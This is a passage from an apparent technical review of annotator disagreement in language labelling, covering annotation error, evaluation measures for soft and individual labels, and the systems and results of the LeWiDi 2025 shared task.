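These are shares of all labels, including the ones nobody disputed. For a rough idea of how much of the disagreement was error, one can count only the labels beyond one per pair. There were 378 of these at first, 249 after the self-check and 142 after the peer check. By this count, errors made up about a third of the disagreement under the lenient rule and about three-fifths under the strict one. (A few pairs may have lost their only label, so the count is approximate.)

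Neither figure is a general error rate. The pairs came from a pool chosen for low agreement, and trained linguists who have to justify every answer probably make fewer errors than crowdworkers who spend 13 seconds on each one.

The self-check can also err in either direction. An annotator who reads three confident explanations for another label may abandon a reasonable view, although leaving out the names should reduce the pressure. A stubborn annotator may approve a bad explanation twice. The two checks disagreed most on the neutral label, where 92 of the 153 explanations rejected by the other check were still approved by their own authors. The experiment does not show whether those 92 are unpopular readings or mistakes that their authors can't see.

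Even so, having the same people judge the same items twice lets researchers separate an item's difficulty from an annotator's steady tendency to differ from the others, which a single round does not allow. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the dataset to test a statistical framework for this reason.

### Tasks with an official answer

Agreement is also low on some medical tasks that most people consider objective, although language may still be a special case. The kappas mentioned earlier were 0.25 for ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for ischaemia, and Basile and colleagues also cite 0.23 for detecting phase lag, a delay between signals, in recordings of the body's electrical activity.

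The low kappas are real, but they come from difficult cases and don't show that experts generally disagree this much. In *Inter-pathologist and pathology report agreement for ovarian tumor characteristics*, Barnard, Pyden and colleagues (2018) had two pathologists independently review slides from 459 cancers. They concluded that agreement on tumour type and grade was good overall but lower between the pathologists' consensus review and the original pathology reports. The 0.25 probably describes some narrower comparison. The ischaemia figure comes from *Agreement in electrocardiogram interpretation in patients with septic shock* (Mehta, Granton and colleagues, 2011), a study of heart recordings (Basile and colleagues write "EEGs", which are brain recordings). Mehta and colleagues did the study because nobody knew how reliable such readings were for critically ill patients.

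*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,323 answers from 299 people in Ecuador and Peru to questions about COVID-19, such as how it spreads and whether masks can be reused. Four trained students at Arizona State University scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched official health guidance, with intermediate scores for partly correct answers. They gave 17,305 scores, fewer than three per answer on average. On the seven main questions, kappa, weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.42 to 0.70, so the students still disagreed despite their training and a written standard.

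Kellert and colleagues then divided the variance of the scores by source. Differences between questions accounted for 33.7%, differences between annotators for 1.1%, and everything else for 65.1%. They conclude that the difficulty of the questions drives disagreement and that the annotators hardly matter.

The figures don't support this conclusion, because they break down the variation in all the scores, not just the variation between annotators. Even if all four students had agreed on the score for every answer, the questions could still have accounted for a third of the variance, because respondents knew more about some topics than others. On how COVID-19 spreads, the most and least educated groups were 0.515 apart in average score. The 1.1% does show that no student was consistently much harsher or more lenient than the rest. But two students can be equally strict on average and still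 disagree about particular answers, and that disagreement is part of the remaining 65.1%, along with differences between respondents.

The study's more useful finding is that the level of annotator agreement can affect research conclusions. Urban respondents scored higher than rural ones on questions with high agreement but lower on those with medium agreement, a reversal that an overall average hides. However, the two sets contain different questions, so the reversal may come mainly from their subject matter rather than the level of agreement.

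### What does the annotator's identity explain?

The four students were all between 19 and 22 and attended the same university, so the study could show little about the effect of background. Research on toxic language gives more reason to expect such an effect. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies, including one by Sap and colleagues from 2022, in which annotators' political or racial attitudes correlated with their judgments of toxicity, including how they rated African American English. They also cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Fleisig and colleagues add a finding that merged labels agree disproportionately with those of white annotators.

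Other studies found much weaker effects. In the hate speech study mentioned earlier (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023), demographic traits were poor predictors on their own. Xu and Jurgens conclude from this that a model may gain little from knowing annotators' demographics. They also report that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment, word similarity, or inference.

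Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different annotator traits. Political and racial attitudes bear much more directly on what counts as toxic than age or education does, so it is not surprising that someone's views on racism are a better predictor of how she labels a racist joke than her age is.

The rest comes from confusing groups with individuals. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose that 60% of one group would call a comment toxic and 40% of another, equally large group would. A reasonably large survey would easily detect the difference. But someone who guesses an annotator's label from her group will be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Two people from the same group will agree 52% of the time, and two people from different groups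 48%.

The same small difference has a much larger effect on gold labels. With five-person panels, as in the earlier example, the first group would produce a majority for "toxic" about 68% of the time and the second only 32%. Recruitment can matter a great deal even when demographics are nearly useless for predicting an individual's answer. Researchers who want to preserve perspectives need to recruit broadly, but they can't assume that women, or people over 60, share a single perspective. They also can't use demographics to find errors, since a woman who disagrees with most other women in the data may have thought about the item more carefully than they did.

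### When carelessness passes as perspective

Valette's point about careless clicks therefore leads to a broader objection, that perspectivists have stopped using agreement to test the quality of labels and have no general replacement. Without one, developers may train models to reproduce annotators' mistakes.

Annotator error can be mistaken for real disagreement. About two-fifths of Nie and colleagues' would-be annotators failed an easy test, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time. Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivism to have limited use until researchers can maintain quality without discarding disagreement.

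Control items are the cheapest remedy for annotation error, but a good annotator can pass all of them and still make mistakes on other items. Asking annotators to explain their labels and checking the explanations later catches many of those mistakes, but it takes a lot of time. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. Few developers would pay for that much work on a training set of half a million examples.

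The method may also work less well for the tasks that perspectivists care about most. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried it only on inference in English, where an annotator can see that an explanation misreads the sentence. If someone reports that a joke offended her and says the same a month later, she has confirmed that her reaction is stable, and there may be nothing further to verify. A peer check would be worse, because people who weren't offended could outvote her, as they can when labels are set by majority vote.

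The objection is a strong one against keeping all labels on principle, but it does not support majority voting, which is also a poor test for error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen each one. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 42 were errors according to the self-check. That is well above the 14.7% among all labels, so unpopular labels are worth rechecking. But deleting all 100 would remove 58 labels that at least one annotator still considered valid, and would leave 87 errors in the data. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations found 47 errors in the top 100, and using GPT-4, a 2023 language model that also saw the explanations, found 46.

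A reasonable compromise would be to run the second round on a few hundred items from each new dataset and publish the estimated error rate with the individual labels. Users of the data would then know roughly how much of the disagreement came from labels that the annotators themselves later rejected.

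## How can a model be scored when there is no single right answer?

When a dataset keeps every annotator's label, researchers can test a model in two ways. They can compare its output with the soft label, which is the distribution of the annotators' labels, to see how well it predicts the share of annotators who would call a comment toxic. They can also have it predict each annotator's label, to see how well it predicts which annotators would call the comment toxic. The second approach is called perspectivist evaluation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used both. The competition was part of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same data.

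### Comparing a prediction with the split

The comment that three of five annotators found toxic has a soft label of 0.6 for "toxic". Model X gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 and model Y gives it 0.45. If each model has to choose one label, X chooses "toxic" and matches the majority, while Y chooses "not toxic" and gets no credit. Yet Y's probability is closer to the soft label, differing from it by 0.15, compared with 0.3 for X.

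Two common measures reflect this. Write q(c) for the share of annotators who chose label c and p(c) for the probability the model gives that label. Then, adding over all the labels,

Manhattan distance = Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

cross-entropy = −Σ q(c) × ln p(c)

Manhattan distance and cross-entropy are both averaged over the items in a dataset, and lower scores are better. Manhattan distance sums the absolute differences between the two distributions. For X it is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, and for Y it is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models, weighted by how many annotators chose each label. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

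| Probability of "toxic" | Chosen label | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (model X) | toxic | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 (model Y) | not toxic | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 (exact match) | toxic | 0 | 0.67 |

In the row for 0.5, a model that gives every comment 0.5, regardless of the text, beats both X and Y. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, warn about this weakness in distance measures. Such a model looks accurate on contested items because the annotators' split is also close to even. On a comment that all five annotators found toxic, its Manhattan distance would be 1. A test set therefore needs plenty of items on which people agree, or a model that always gives 0.5 will score well.

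### What is wrong with cross-entropy?

The organisers of the 2023 LeWiDi task used cross-entropy as their main measure, alongside a conventional score against gold labels (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023), but dropped cross-entropy for the 2025 edition. Leonardelli and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment by Rizzi and others, who found that cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance, or the similar Euclidean distance, suited two-label tasks better. They also found that the measures they examined were limited in how fair a comparison they gave on tasks with more than two labels.

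Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous comment but 0.67 on the three-to-two comment. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.52 on a unanimous comment scores 0.65, slightly better than the perfect prediction on the split one. Average cross-entropy therefore depends on how divided the annotators were as well as on how good the model is, so averages from two datasets are not directly comparable.

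A simple fix is to subtract the score of a perfect prediction from each item's cross-entropy. The result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for an exact match. In the example, it is 0.31 for X and 0.05 for Y. The amount subtracted is the same for every model, so the models' ranking on the same data does not change.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and whether that is a fault depends on the use. If 60% of annotators chose one of two labels, predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 for that label are equally far from 0.6, but their cross-entropies are 0.98 and 0.87. A prediction of 0.999 gives 2.76, and a model that gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose gets an infinite penalty. A few such items can dominate a test set's average. Someone who wants to know if a model ever rules out a view that people hold may want a severe penalty, although the dissenting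 label may also be an annotator's mistake.

### Rating scales

Manhattan distance does not take the order of the labels into account. Suppose annotators rate how sarcastic a reply is from 1 to 5, and all of them choose 4. A model that puts all its probability on 5 has a Manhattan distance of 2, and so does a model that puts it all on 1, even though 5 is only one point from the annotators' rating and 1 is three points away.

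For rating scales, Leonardelli and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance. Think of each distribution as piles of earth standing at the points of the scale. The distance is the least work it takes to turn the model's piles into the annotators', where work is the amount of earth times how far it has to travel:

Wasserstein distance = minimum of Σ T(h, k) × |h − k|

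Here T(h, k) is the amount of probability moved from point h to point k, and the minimum is over all ways of moving it that produce the annotators' distribution. If every annotator chose 4, a prediction of 5 has a distance of 1 and a prediction of 1 has a distance of 3.

The measure also captures disagreement that an average rating would hide. If half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3. A model that puts all its probability on 3 matches that average, but its distance is 2 because all of that probability would have to move two points to match the annotators' ratings.

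The largest possible Wasserstein distance grows with the length of the rating scale. It is 5 on the 1 to 6 scale in one LeWiDi dataset and 10 on the −5 to 5 scale in another, so Leonardelli and colleagues caution against comparing scores across datasets. The formula also treats every step on a scale as equally large, but annotators may feel that the step from "not at all sarcastic" to "slightly sarcastic" is much bigger than the next one. The organisers want more thought on how to evaluate such ratings.

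### Five labels are a small sample

All these measures treat the soft label as the target, although a soft label from five votes is only a rough estimate. Suppose that a model predicts exactly 0.6 for the comment that 60% of all potential annotators would call toxic. Nobody could do better, but with random panels of five the possible results are:

| Annotators who say "toxic" | Probability | Manhattan distance of a 0.6 prediction |
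|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each distance by its probability and adding the results gives the perfect model an average Manhattan distance of about 0.33 on comments like this one, which is worse than model Y's 0.3 on the original example. Adding more comments to the test set doesn't change this average, because the error comes from how few annotators label each comment. With 100 annotators per comment, as in ChaosNLI, the average falls to about 0.08.

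Many perspectivist datasets are close to the five-person case. MultiPICo, a collection of short social media exchanges that annotators judged as ironic or not, has about five labels per item on average. In the 2025 competition, the best system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422 on it, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. This gain is modest relative to a perfect score of 0, but if the best achievable score were 0.33, the system would have closed about half the gap. The best achievable score is unknown because it depends on how divided the population is about each exchange, but it is certainly above 0. Researchers can still compare two systems on the same items, as long as they don't treat a system's score as the amount it has left to learn.

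Small panels cause another problem, specific to Manhattan distance. Suppose 90% of the population would call a certain insult toxic. A panel of five will be unanimous 59% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.24, while one that wrongly predicts complete agreement has a lower, and therefore better, distance of 0.20. Developers who choose models by this measure would therefore favour the one that ignores the one person in ten who disagrees, which is the opposite of what perspectivists want.

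Cross-entropy doesn't have this defect. On average over many panels, the prediction that matches the population always gets the best score. The same is true of the soft Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports alongside Manhattan distance:

soft Brier score = Σ (p(c) − q(c))²

For the same insult, the soft Brier score averages 0.036 for the correct prediction of 0.9 and 0.056 for the incorrect prediction of unanimity. The score cannot exceed 2, so no single item can dominate the average as it can with cross-entropy. For two-label data with about five annotators per item, it is therefore safer than either measure the LeWiDi organisers have used.

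### Predicting each annotator's label

In perspectivist evaluation the model receives an item and an annotator's identity, and predicts what that person said. For yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, Leonardelli and colleagues use the average error rate. Their formula simplifies to

error rate for an item = (1/a) × Σ |t(k) − g(k)|

where a is the number of annotators, t(k) is the label that annotator k gave, and g(k) is the model's guess. This is just the share of annotators it got wrong, averaged over the items. For rating scales they divide each gap by s, the range of the scale:

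normalised absolute distance for an item = (1/a) × Σ |t(k) − g(k)| / s

In one item from their sarcasm data, someone replies "hi" to a greeting. Four annotators rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 6. A model that guesses 1 for all four is off by 0, 2, 0 and 1 points, a total of 3. The scale has a range of 5, so the distance is 3 / (4 × 5) = 0.15. Their published formula also multiplies by 100, but their results tables give fractions.

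A model can predict the soft label perfectly and still get individual annotators wrong. Suppose annotators A, B and C found a comment toxic and D and E did not. A model that predicts "toxic" for A, B and D, and "not toxic" for C and E, gets the split exactly right, so its Manhattan distance is 0, but it is wrong about C and D, so its error rate is 0.4. A model that predicts "toxic" for everybody has the same error rate but a Manhattan distance of 0.8. The first model is much better for measuring how divisive the comment is, but neither is any use for filtering comments for D, because both get D's label wrong.

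Every annotator in the competition's test sets also appeared in the training data. A good score therefore shows that a system can predict the labels of people it was trained on, but it may not do as well with new people. Most users of a real system have never labelled anything for its developers, so *PERSEVAL* (2025), a framework for evaluating perspectivist models, treats annotators and users as separate groups.

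### Correcting for people who contradict themselves

An annotator's recorded label may also differ from her settled opinion. If five people all find a set of comments toxic but each clicks the wrong button one time in ten, at least one will appear to dissent on 41% of those comments, and a model that predicts their real opinions will lose marks each time.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes correcting for this by estimating how consistent annotators are with themselves, using that estimate to separate stable opinions from noise, and comparing each of a model's predictions with every annotator's stable opinion. The method works with any dataset that has several annotators per item.

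On a comment toxicity task, the correction lowered a model's area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) from 0.95 to 0.73. This score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The task looked nearly solved under the usual test against merged labels, but the corrected score is about halfway between guessing and perfect sorting.

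Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) connects the result with the familiar complaint that automated moderation does very well in technical tests but still leaves many people unhappy with its decisions. At least two of the five annotators will disagree with any single verdict on the three-to-two comment, however good the model is.

For the same reason, the drop is not entirely due to model error. A model that gives each comment the same score for everybody cannot reach 1 when people's stable opinions conflict, so 0.73 should be compared with the best score such a model could achieve. The correction also treats consistent answers as real opinions, so it would miss an annotator who misreads the guidelines the same way every time.

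### When should a model be confident?

Developers often check a model's calibration, meaning whether its confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8, that label should be right about 80% of the time. The usual test compares the model's choice with the gold label, and Baan and colleagues objected to this in their 2022 paper *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

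Suppose annotators split three to two in favour of "toxic" on each of 100 comments, so the gold label is always "toxic". A model that predicts 0.6 for each comment matches the annotators exactly, but it appears underconfident by 40 percentage points on the usual calibration test because its chosen label is always right. A model that predicts 1 for each comment appears perfectly calibrated. A developer who used this test to improve calibration would train the model to express certainty about comments on which people disagree.

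Baan and colleagues compare the model with the annotators on each item instead, in three ways. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) gives the formulas for two of them. The distribution error is the total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance, so it is 0.3 for X and 0.15 for Y. The entropy error compares how spread out the two distributions are:

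entropy error = H(model) − H(annotators)

H is entropy, which for two labels ranges from 0 (everyone agrees) to 0.69 nats (an even split). The annotators' entropy is 0.67. X's is only 0.33, so its entropy error is −0.35 and its prediction is much too confident. Y's error is about 0.02.

Entropy alone can mislead. If 60% of annotators label an item "toxic" and a model predicts 0.4, the model has reversed the split, but its entropy error is exactly 0. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining check, which is whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators. Y fails this check because it gives "not toxic" the higher probability.

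Small panels affect these checks at least as much as they affect the distances. Pastor and Oostdijk partly reduce this problem by grouping items. Their version of calibration tests whether the items that a model scores at about 0.6 received about 60% of the votes on average. In a large group, chance differences between panels largely cancel out.

### Does the best model depend on the measure?

Pastor and Oostdijk's own results show how much a conventional score can miss. They trained models to detect enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. If someone writes that she won't get vaccinated because she hopes to have children, the unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. Five annotators judged each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration and disagreed on 37%.

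One of their models learned from the soft labels. Another, called betabin, learned to predict how many of the five annotators would see an enthymeme. On 148 test tweets, the two had nearly equal macro-F1, a conventional score against gold labels, at 0.671 and 0.675. But betabin's Manhattan distance was 13% lower, and its grouped calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.114 for the soft-label model. Betabin was also better at telling contested tweets from clear ones, though the correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators' was still weak, at 0.28 compared with 0.17.

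The study added a simple check for a model that always hedges. It takes the average probability the model gives to tweets that all five annotators called enthymemes, minus the average it gives to tweets that none of them did. A perfect model would score 1, and one that always gave 0.5 would score 0. The soft-label model scored 0.19 and betabin 0.29, so both hedged a great deal even where people agreed.

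Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) conclude in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* that the best model depends on the measure. They built five versions of a system that predicts individual labels, each with different information about the annotator, such as an ID, a demographic profile or a summary of past labels. No version was best on every measure across the four LeWiDi datasets. On the sarcasm ratings, the version with the profile and past labels had the smallest distance from the annotators' scores, the one with the ID and past labels had the best F1, and the one with only the ID had the best ROC AUC.

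The conclusion is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. The five distances on the sarcasm data ranged only from 0.226 to 0.232, and the F1 scores from 23.1 to 23.8 out of 100, so chance could easily explain the order. On the irony data, the version with the profile and past labels had the lowest error rate of the five on the development data, at 0.318, but the highest on the official test data, at 0.353. Changing the data changed the ranking at least as much as changing the measure did.

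Broader comparisons seem to be more stable. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compares 14 training methods on six datasets with six measures, and finds that training on individual labels or soft labels does best across the measures. A researcher can probably trust a large, repeated advantage whichever sensible measure she uses. Papers that report several measures make it easier to distinguish such an advantage from a narrow win on one measure, which is very weak evidence.

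### Predicting a split without knowing its cause

A good soft score doesn't show that a model can identify why people disagree. Suppose three out of five annotators label each of two comments, "Nice work" and "I hate boomers", as hateful. They disagree about the first because they can't tell whether it is sarcastic. The second is clear, but they disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. A model that predicts 0.6 for both gets a perfect score, even if it has only learned that short, mildly negative comments tend to split people.

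Khurana and colleagues call the first kind of input ambiguous and the second, which has several valid perspectives, polyphonic. They argue that a model should respond differently to each, identifying the possible readings of an ambiguous comment and the different views of a polyphonic one. They propose seven things to evaluate in a model that deals with subjective questions:

1. whether it recognises that an input is subjective at all
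2. whether it recognises ambiguity, polyphony or both
3. whether it recognises the reason for the subjectivity
4. whether it predicts people's judgments accurately
5. whether its probabilities match how common each opinion is
6. whether it represents all perspectives, including those of minorities
7. whether it conveys this to users without making the system worse to use

Distance measures, cross-entropy and error rates mainly address the fourth and fifth. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and found that most concentrated on the fourth. None explicitly tested the second or studied the seventh, and only one explicitly tested the third, by checking whether models could produce and recognise the different readings of an ambiguous sentence. These counts are rough because the search was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper.

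The last two aims can also conflict, as the paper acknowledges, because a chatbot that lists every perspective on every question would soon exhaust its users. Some applications need only some of these aims. A website that sends divisive comments to human moderators, for example, only needs a model that can find them, because the moderators can work out for themselves why the comments are divisive.

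The reasons matter more when a model has to deal with unfamiliar material. Pastor and Oostdijk found that their enthymeme models relied on explicit signs of argument and missed links that readers had to infer, which are central to the task. They also acknowledge that soft measures cannot distinguish a valid difference of interpretation from inconsistent annotation. They tried adding a measure based on annotators' habits. When the other four annotators agreed, one annotator voted against them 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. The measure checks whether a model's largest errors fall on votes that are out of character for the annotator. This gives a useful hint about carelessness, but an annotator may have thought carefully about an unusual vote.

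A more direct test would change the supposed cause of the disagreement and check whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. If researchers add an earlier message that makes "Nice work" plainly sincere, a model that has learned to detect the ambiguity should predict much more agreement. The same kind of clarification should barely change its prediction for "I hate boomers", because the writer's meaning was already clear. New annotators would have to label the altered versions to confirm that people respond this way.

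## How do models learn from disagreement, and what did the shared tasks find?

A model can learn to predict how people's labels will split, or what one person will say, only if its training data still contains the disagreement. Some methods need only a small change to the training file, while others model each annotator's habits. Teams in the LeWiDi shared tasks tried many of these methods on the same datasets. Their best systems beat simple baselines easily on some datasets and barely on the rest.

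### Copies and soft labels

The simplest method copies each item once per label. Suppose the model gives "toxic" a probability of p for the comment that three of five annotators found toxic. The usual logarithmic penalties for the five copies add up to

total penalty = −3 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p)

This penalty is smallest at p = 0.6, so training moves the model towards the annotators' split. After a majority vote, the comment would have a single entry with a penalty of −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training would then make the model increasingly certain about a comment that two in five annotators found harmless.

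Training on soft labels is almost equivalent, because the total above is exactly five times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a soft label of 0.6. The two methods differ only in their weights, since a comment with 20 labels counts 20 times when it is copied for each label but once when it has a soft label. Giving it more weight makes sense because a larger panel gives a better estimate of the split, but the effect can be extreme. Items in the MultiPICo irony data have between 2 and 21 labels, so copying would give some of them about ten times the influence of others.

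Peterson and others (2019) trained image classifiers on soft labels and found that they performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on single labels. For language tasks, Fornaciari and others (2021) trained a model to predict the majority label with one output and the soft label with another. Training penalizes errors on both outputs, so a very confident prediction about a contested item is penalized even when it matches the majority. They report that adding the soft label also improved predictions of the gold label, so even a developer who thinks every item has one right answer might want to keep the annotators' votes.

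### One model, many annotators

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) kept track of who gave which label by training a model with a separate output for each annotator. A shared encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, turns those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's label. During training, each label updates only the encoder and the head of the annotator who gave it. To predict the majority label or the split, the developer counts the heads' predictions. On seven yes-or-no tasks, this method did as well as or better than training on majority labels, even at predicting the majority label.

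The method struggles when each person has labelled only a few items, as *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* warns. In the sarcasm data from LeWiDi 2025, each annotator rated about 29 training items on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. If an encoder produces 384 numbers, a linear head for the six ratings has more than 2,300 weights to learn from about 29 ratings.

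The paper's alternative is to represent each annotator with a short, learned list of numbers, called an annotator embedding, which the model combines with its representation of the text. Annotators can then share one output layer. If two people label alike, their embeddings can end up close together, and what the model learns from one person's labels helps it predict the other's.

Several 2025 entrants used versions of this idea. Nguyen and Thin (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, turned each item into one training example per annotator and added the annotator's known traits, such as age and gender, to the text. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, adapted DisCo, an existing design that jointly models the distribution of labels for each item and each annotator. Sarumi and colleagues added information about each annotator to the text as special markers.

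A model with a separate head or learned embedding for each annotator has neither for a new annotator, so the developer must collect some of that person's labels and train again.

### Showing a language model someone's earlier labels

Large language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A simple way to try to imitate an annotator, then, is to put some of the person's earlier labels in the prompt and ask the model for the next one.

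In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with ten earlier labels per annotator. Without any extra training, they asked each of three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) to predict each annotator's label separately, then merged the predictions into a soft label.

They compared two ways of choosing the ten examples. One kept roughly the same mix of labels that the annotator usually gave. The other looked for items similar to the new one while avoiding near-duplicates, by repeatedly adding the item with the highest value of

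0.7 × (similarity to the new item) − 0.3 × (similarity to the closest example already chosen)

The choice made little difference to GPT-4o. Its error in predicting individual annotators on the sarcasm data was 0.172 with the usual mix of labels and 0.175 with similar items. Similar items did slightly better on the irony data.

The other leading system, Opt-ICL, combined examples in the prompt with training. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, began with a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that had no chat training. They then took these steps:

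1. They trained it on more than 40 datasets that involve human variation, chance or uncertainty, all in the same format. They call this step Spectrum Tuning.
2. They trained it again on each competition dataset. Every training sequence contained one annotator's labels, so the model practised adapting to a person from the examples before it.
3. For each prediction, they gave it a task description, any demographic details, and as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit in 3,000 tokens (word pieces), followed by the new item.
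4. They read off the probability that the model gave to each possible label.

For yes-or-no questions they submitted the more probable label. For ratings they submitted the median, which has the smallest expected distance from the true rating if the probabilities are accurate. For example, if the model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 to ratings of 1, 2 and 3, the most probable rating is 1, but a guess of 2 is off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.95 for a guess of 1.

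To predict the soft label, they averaged the distributions for the people who had labelled the item. For two of the datasets they also mixed in the single-answer predictions, because this worked better on the development data. The target was therefore the split in a known panel, which gives a system more information than the split in a random group of five would.

### Three editions of LeWiDi

The first edition of the shared task, in 2021, had six widely used corpora, some for language tasks and some for image classification. More than 100 teams downloaded the data but few submitted results. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the baselines may have been too hard to beat, or that teams needed expertise in both language and images. Only one of the tasks, judging humour, was subjective, and all the text was in English.

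In 2023 the organisers dropped the images, added Arabic and chose subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. More than 130 groups registered, 30 submitted predictions and 13 wrote papers about their systems. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, the organisers wrote that the variety of datasets had made entrants think about the whole problem instead of a solution for one dataset, but their 2025 paper says the 2023 teams had tailored their systems to each dataset. In 2025 every team that described a system for more than one dataset used the same general method for all of them.

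The 2025 edition was smaller. Fifty-three people registered, 15 teams submitted predictions and nine wrote papers. The organisers supplied four datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Possible labels | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (MultiPICo) | 18,778 online posts with replies, in nine languages | ironic or not | 506 | about 120 | 3,756 |
| Sarcasm | 7,036 replies to imagined situations, in English | 1 to 6 | 872 | about 29 | 704 |
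| Paraphrase | 500 pairs of questions from the website Quora | −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 | 50 |
| Inference (VariErr NLI) | 500 pairs of sentences | one or more of entailment, neutral and contradiction | 4 | about 360 | 50 |

Annotators can disagree widely. One paraphrase item pairs "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated it −1, −3, 5 and 4.

The inference labels come from the first round of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' experiment, so they include the roughly 15% that were counted as errors in the later self-check. A system could therefore score higher by predicting those errors than by giving a better answer.

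Teams could predict soft labels, individual labels or both. The organisers provided two baselines, which they kept weak to avoid discouraging participants again. One gave random answers, and the other ignored the text and always gave the most common answer. For soft labels, that meant the same distribution for every item. For individual labels, according to Nguyen and Thin, it meant each annotator's own most frequent label, so this baseline used some information about the annotators. Neither baseline was a model trained on majority labels, so the results can show which ways of using disagreement work best, but not whether any of them beats an ordinary model trained on merged labels. The comparison of 14 training methods mentioned earlier is better evidence on that question.

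### Who won in 2025?

Opt-ICL came first overall on both tasks and DeMeVa came second. The table shows error in predicting individual labels. For irony and inference, error is the share of wrong predictions, and for the two rating scales it is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale's range.

| Individual labels | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
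|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Commonest label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.499 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

The scores for soft labels use Manhattan distance for irony and inference and Wasserstein distance for the rating scales:

| Soft labels | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
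|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Commonest distribution | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 0.687 | 1.543 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

On the irony data, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always predicting the most common label, with an error of 0.289 compared with 0.316. Each annotator had about 37 labels in the test set, so the winning system got only about one more label right per annotator than a baseline that does not use the text.

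Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the irony task hard. That can't be the whole reason, because the sarcasm data had even more annotators, with a quarter as many training labels each, and several teams clearly beat the baseline there. Opt-ICL's average error fell from about 1.2 points on the six-point scale to 0.8. The irony data also came in nine languages, and its posts took up more room in Opt-ICL's prompts, which held only about 16 of an annotator's roughly 120 irony labels but nearly all of an annotator's sarcasm ratings. Finally, sarcasm ratings allow partial credit for near misses, which yes-or-no irony labels don't.

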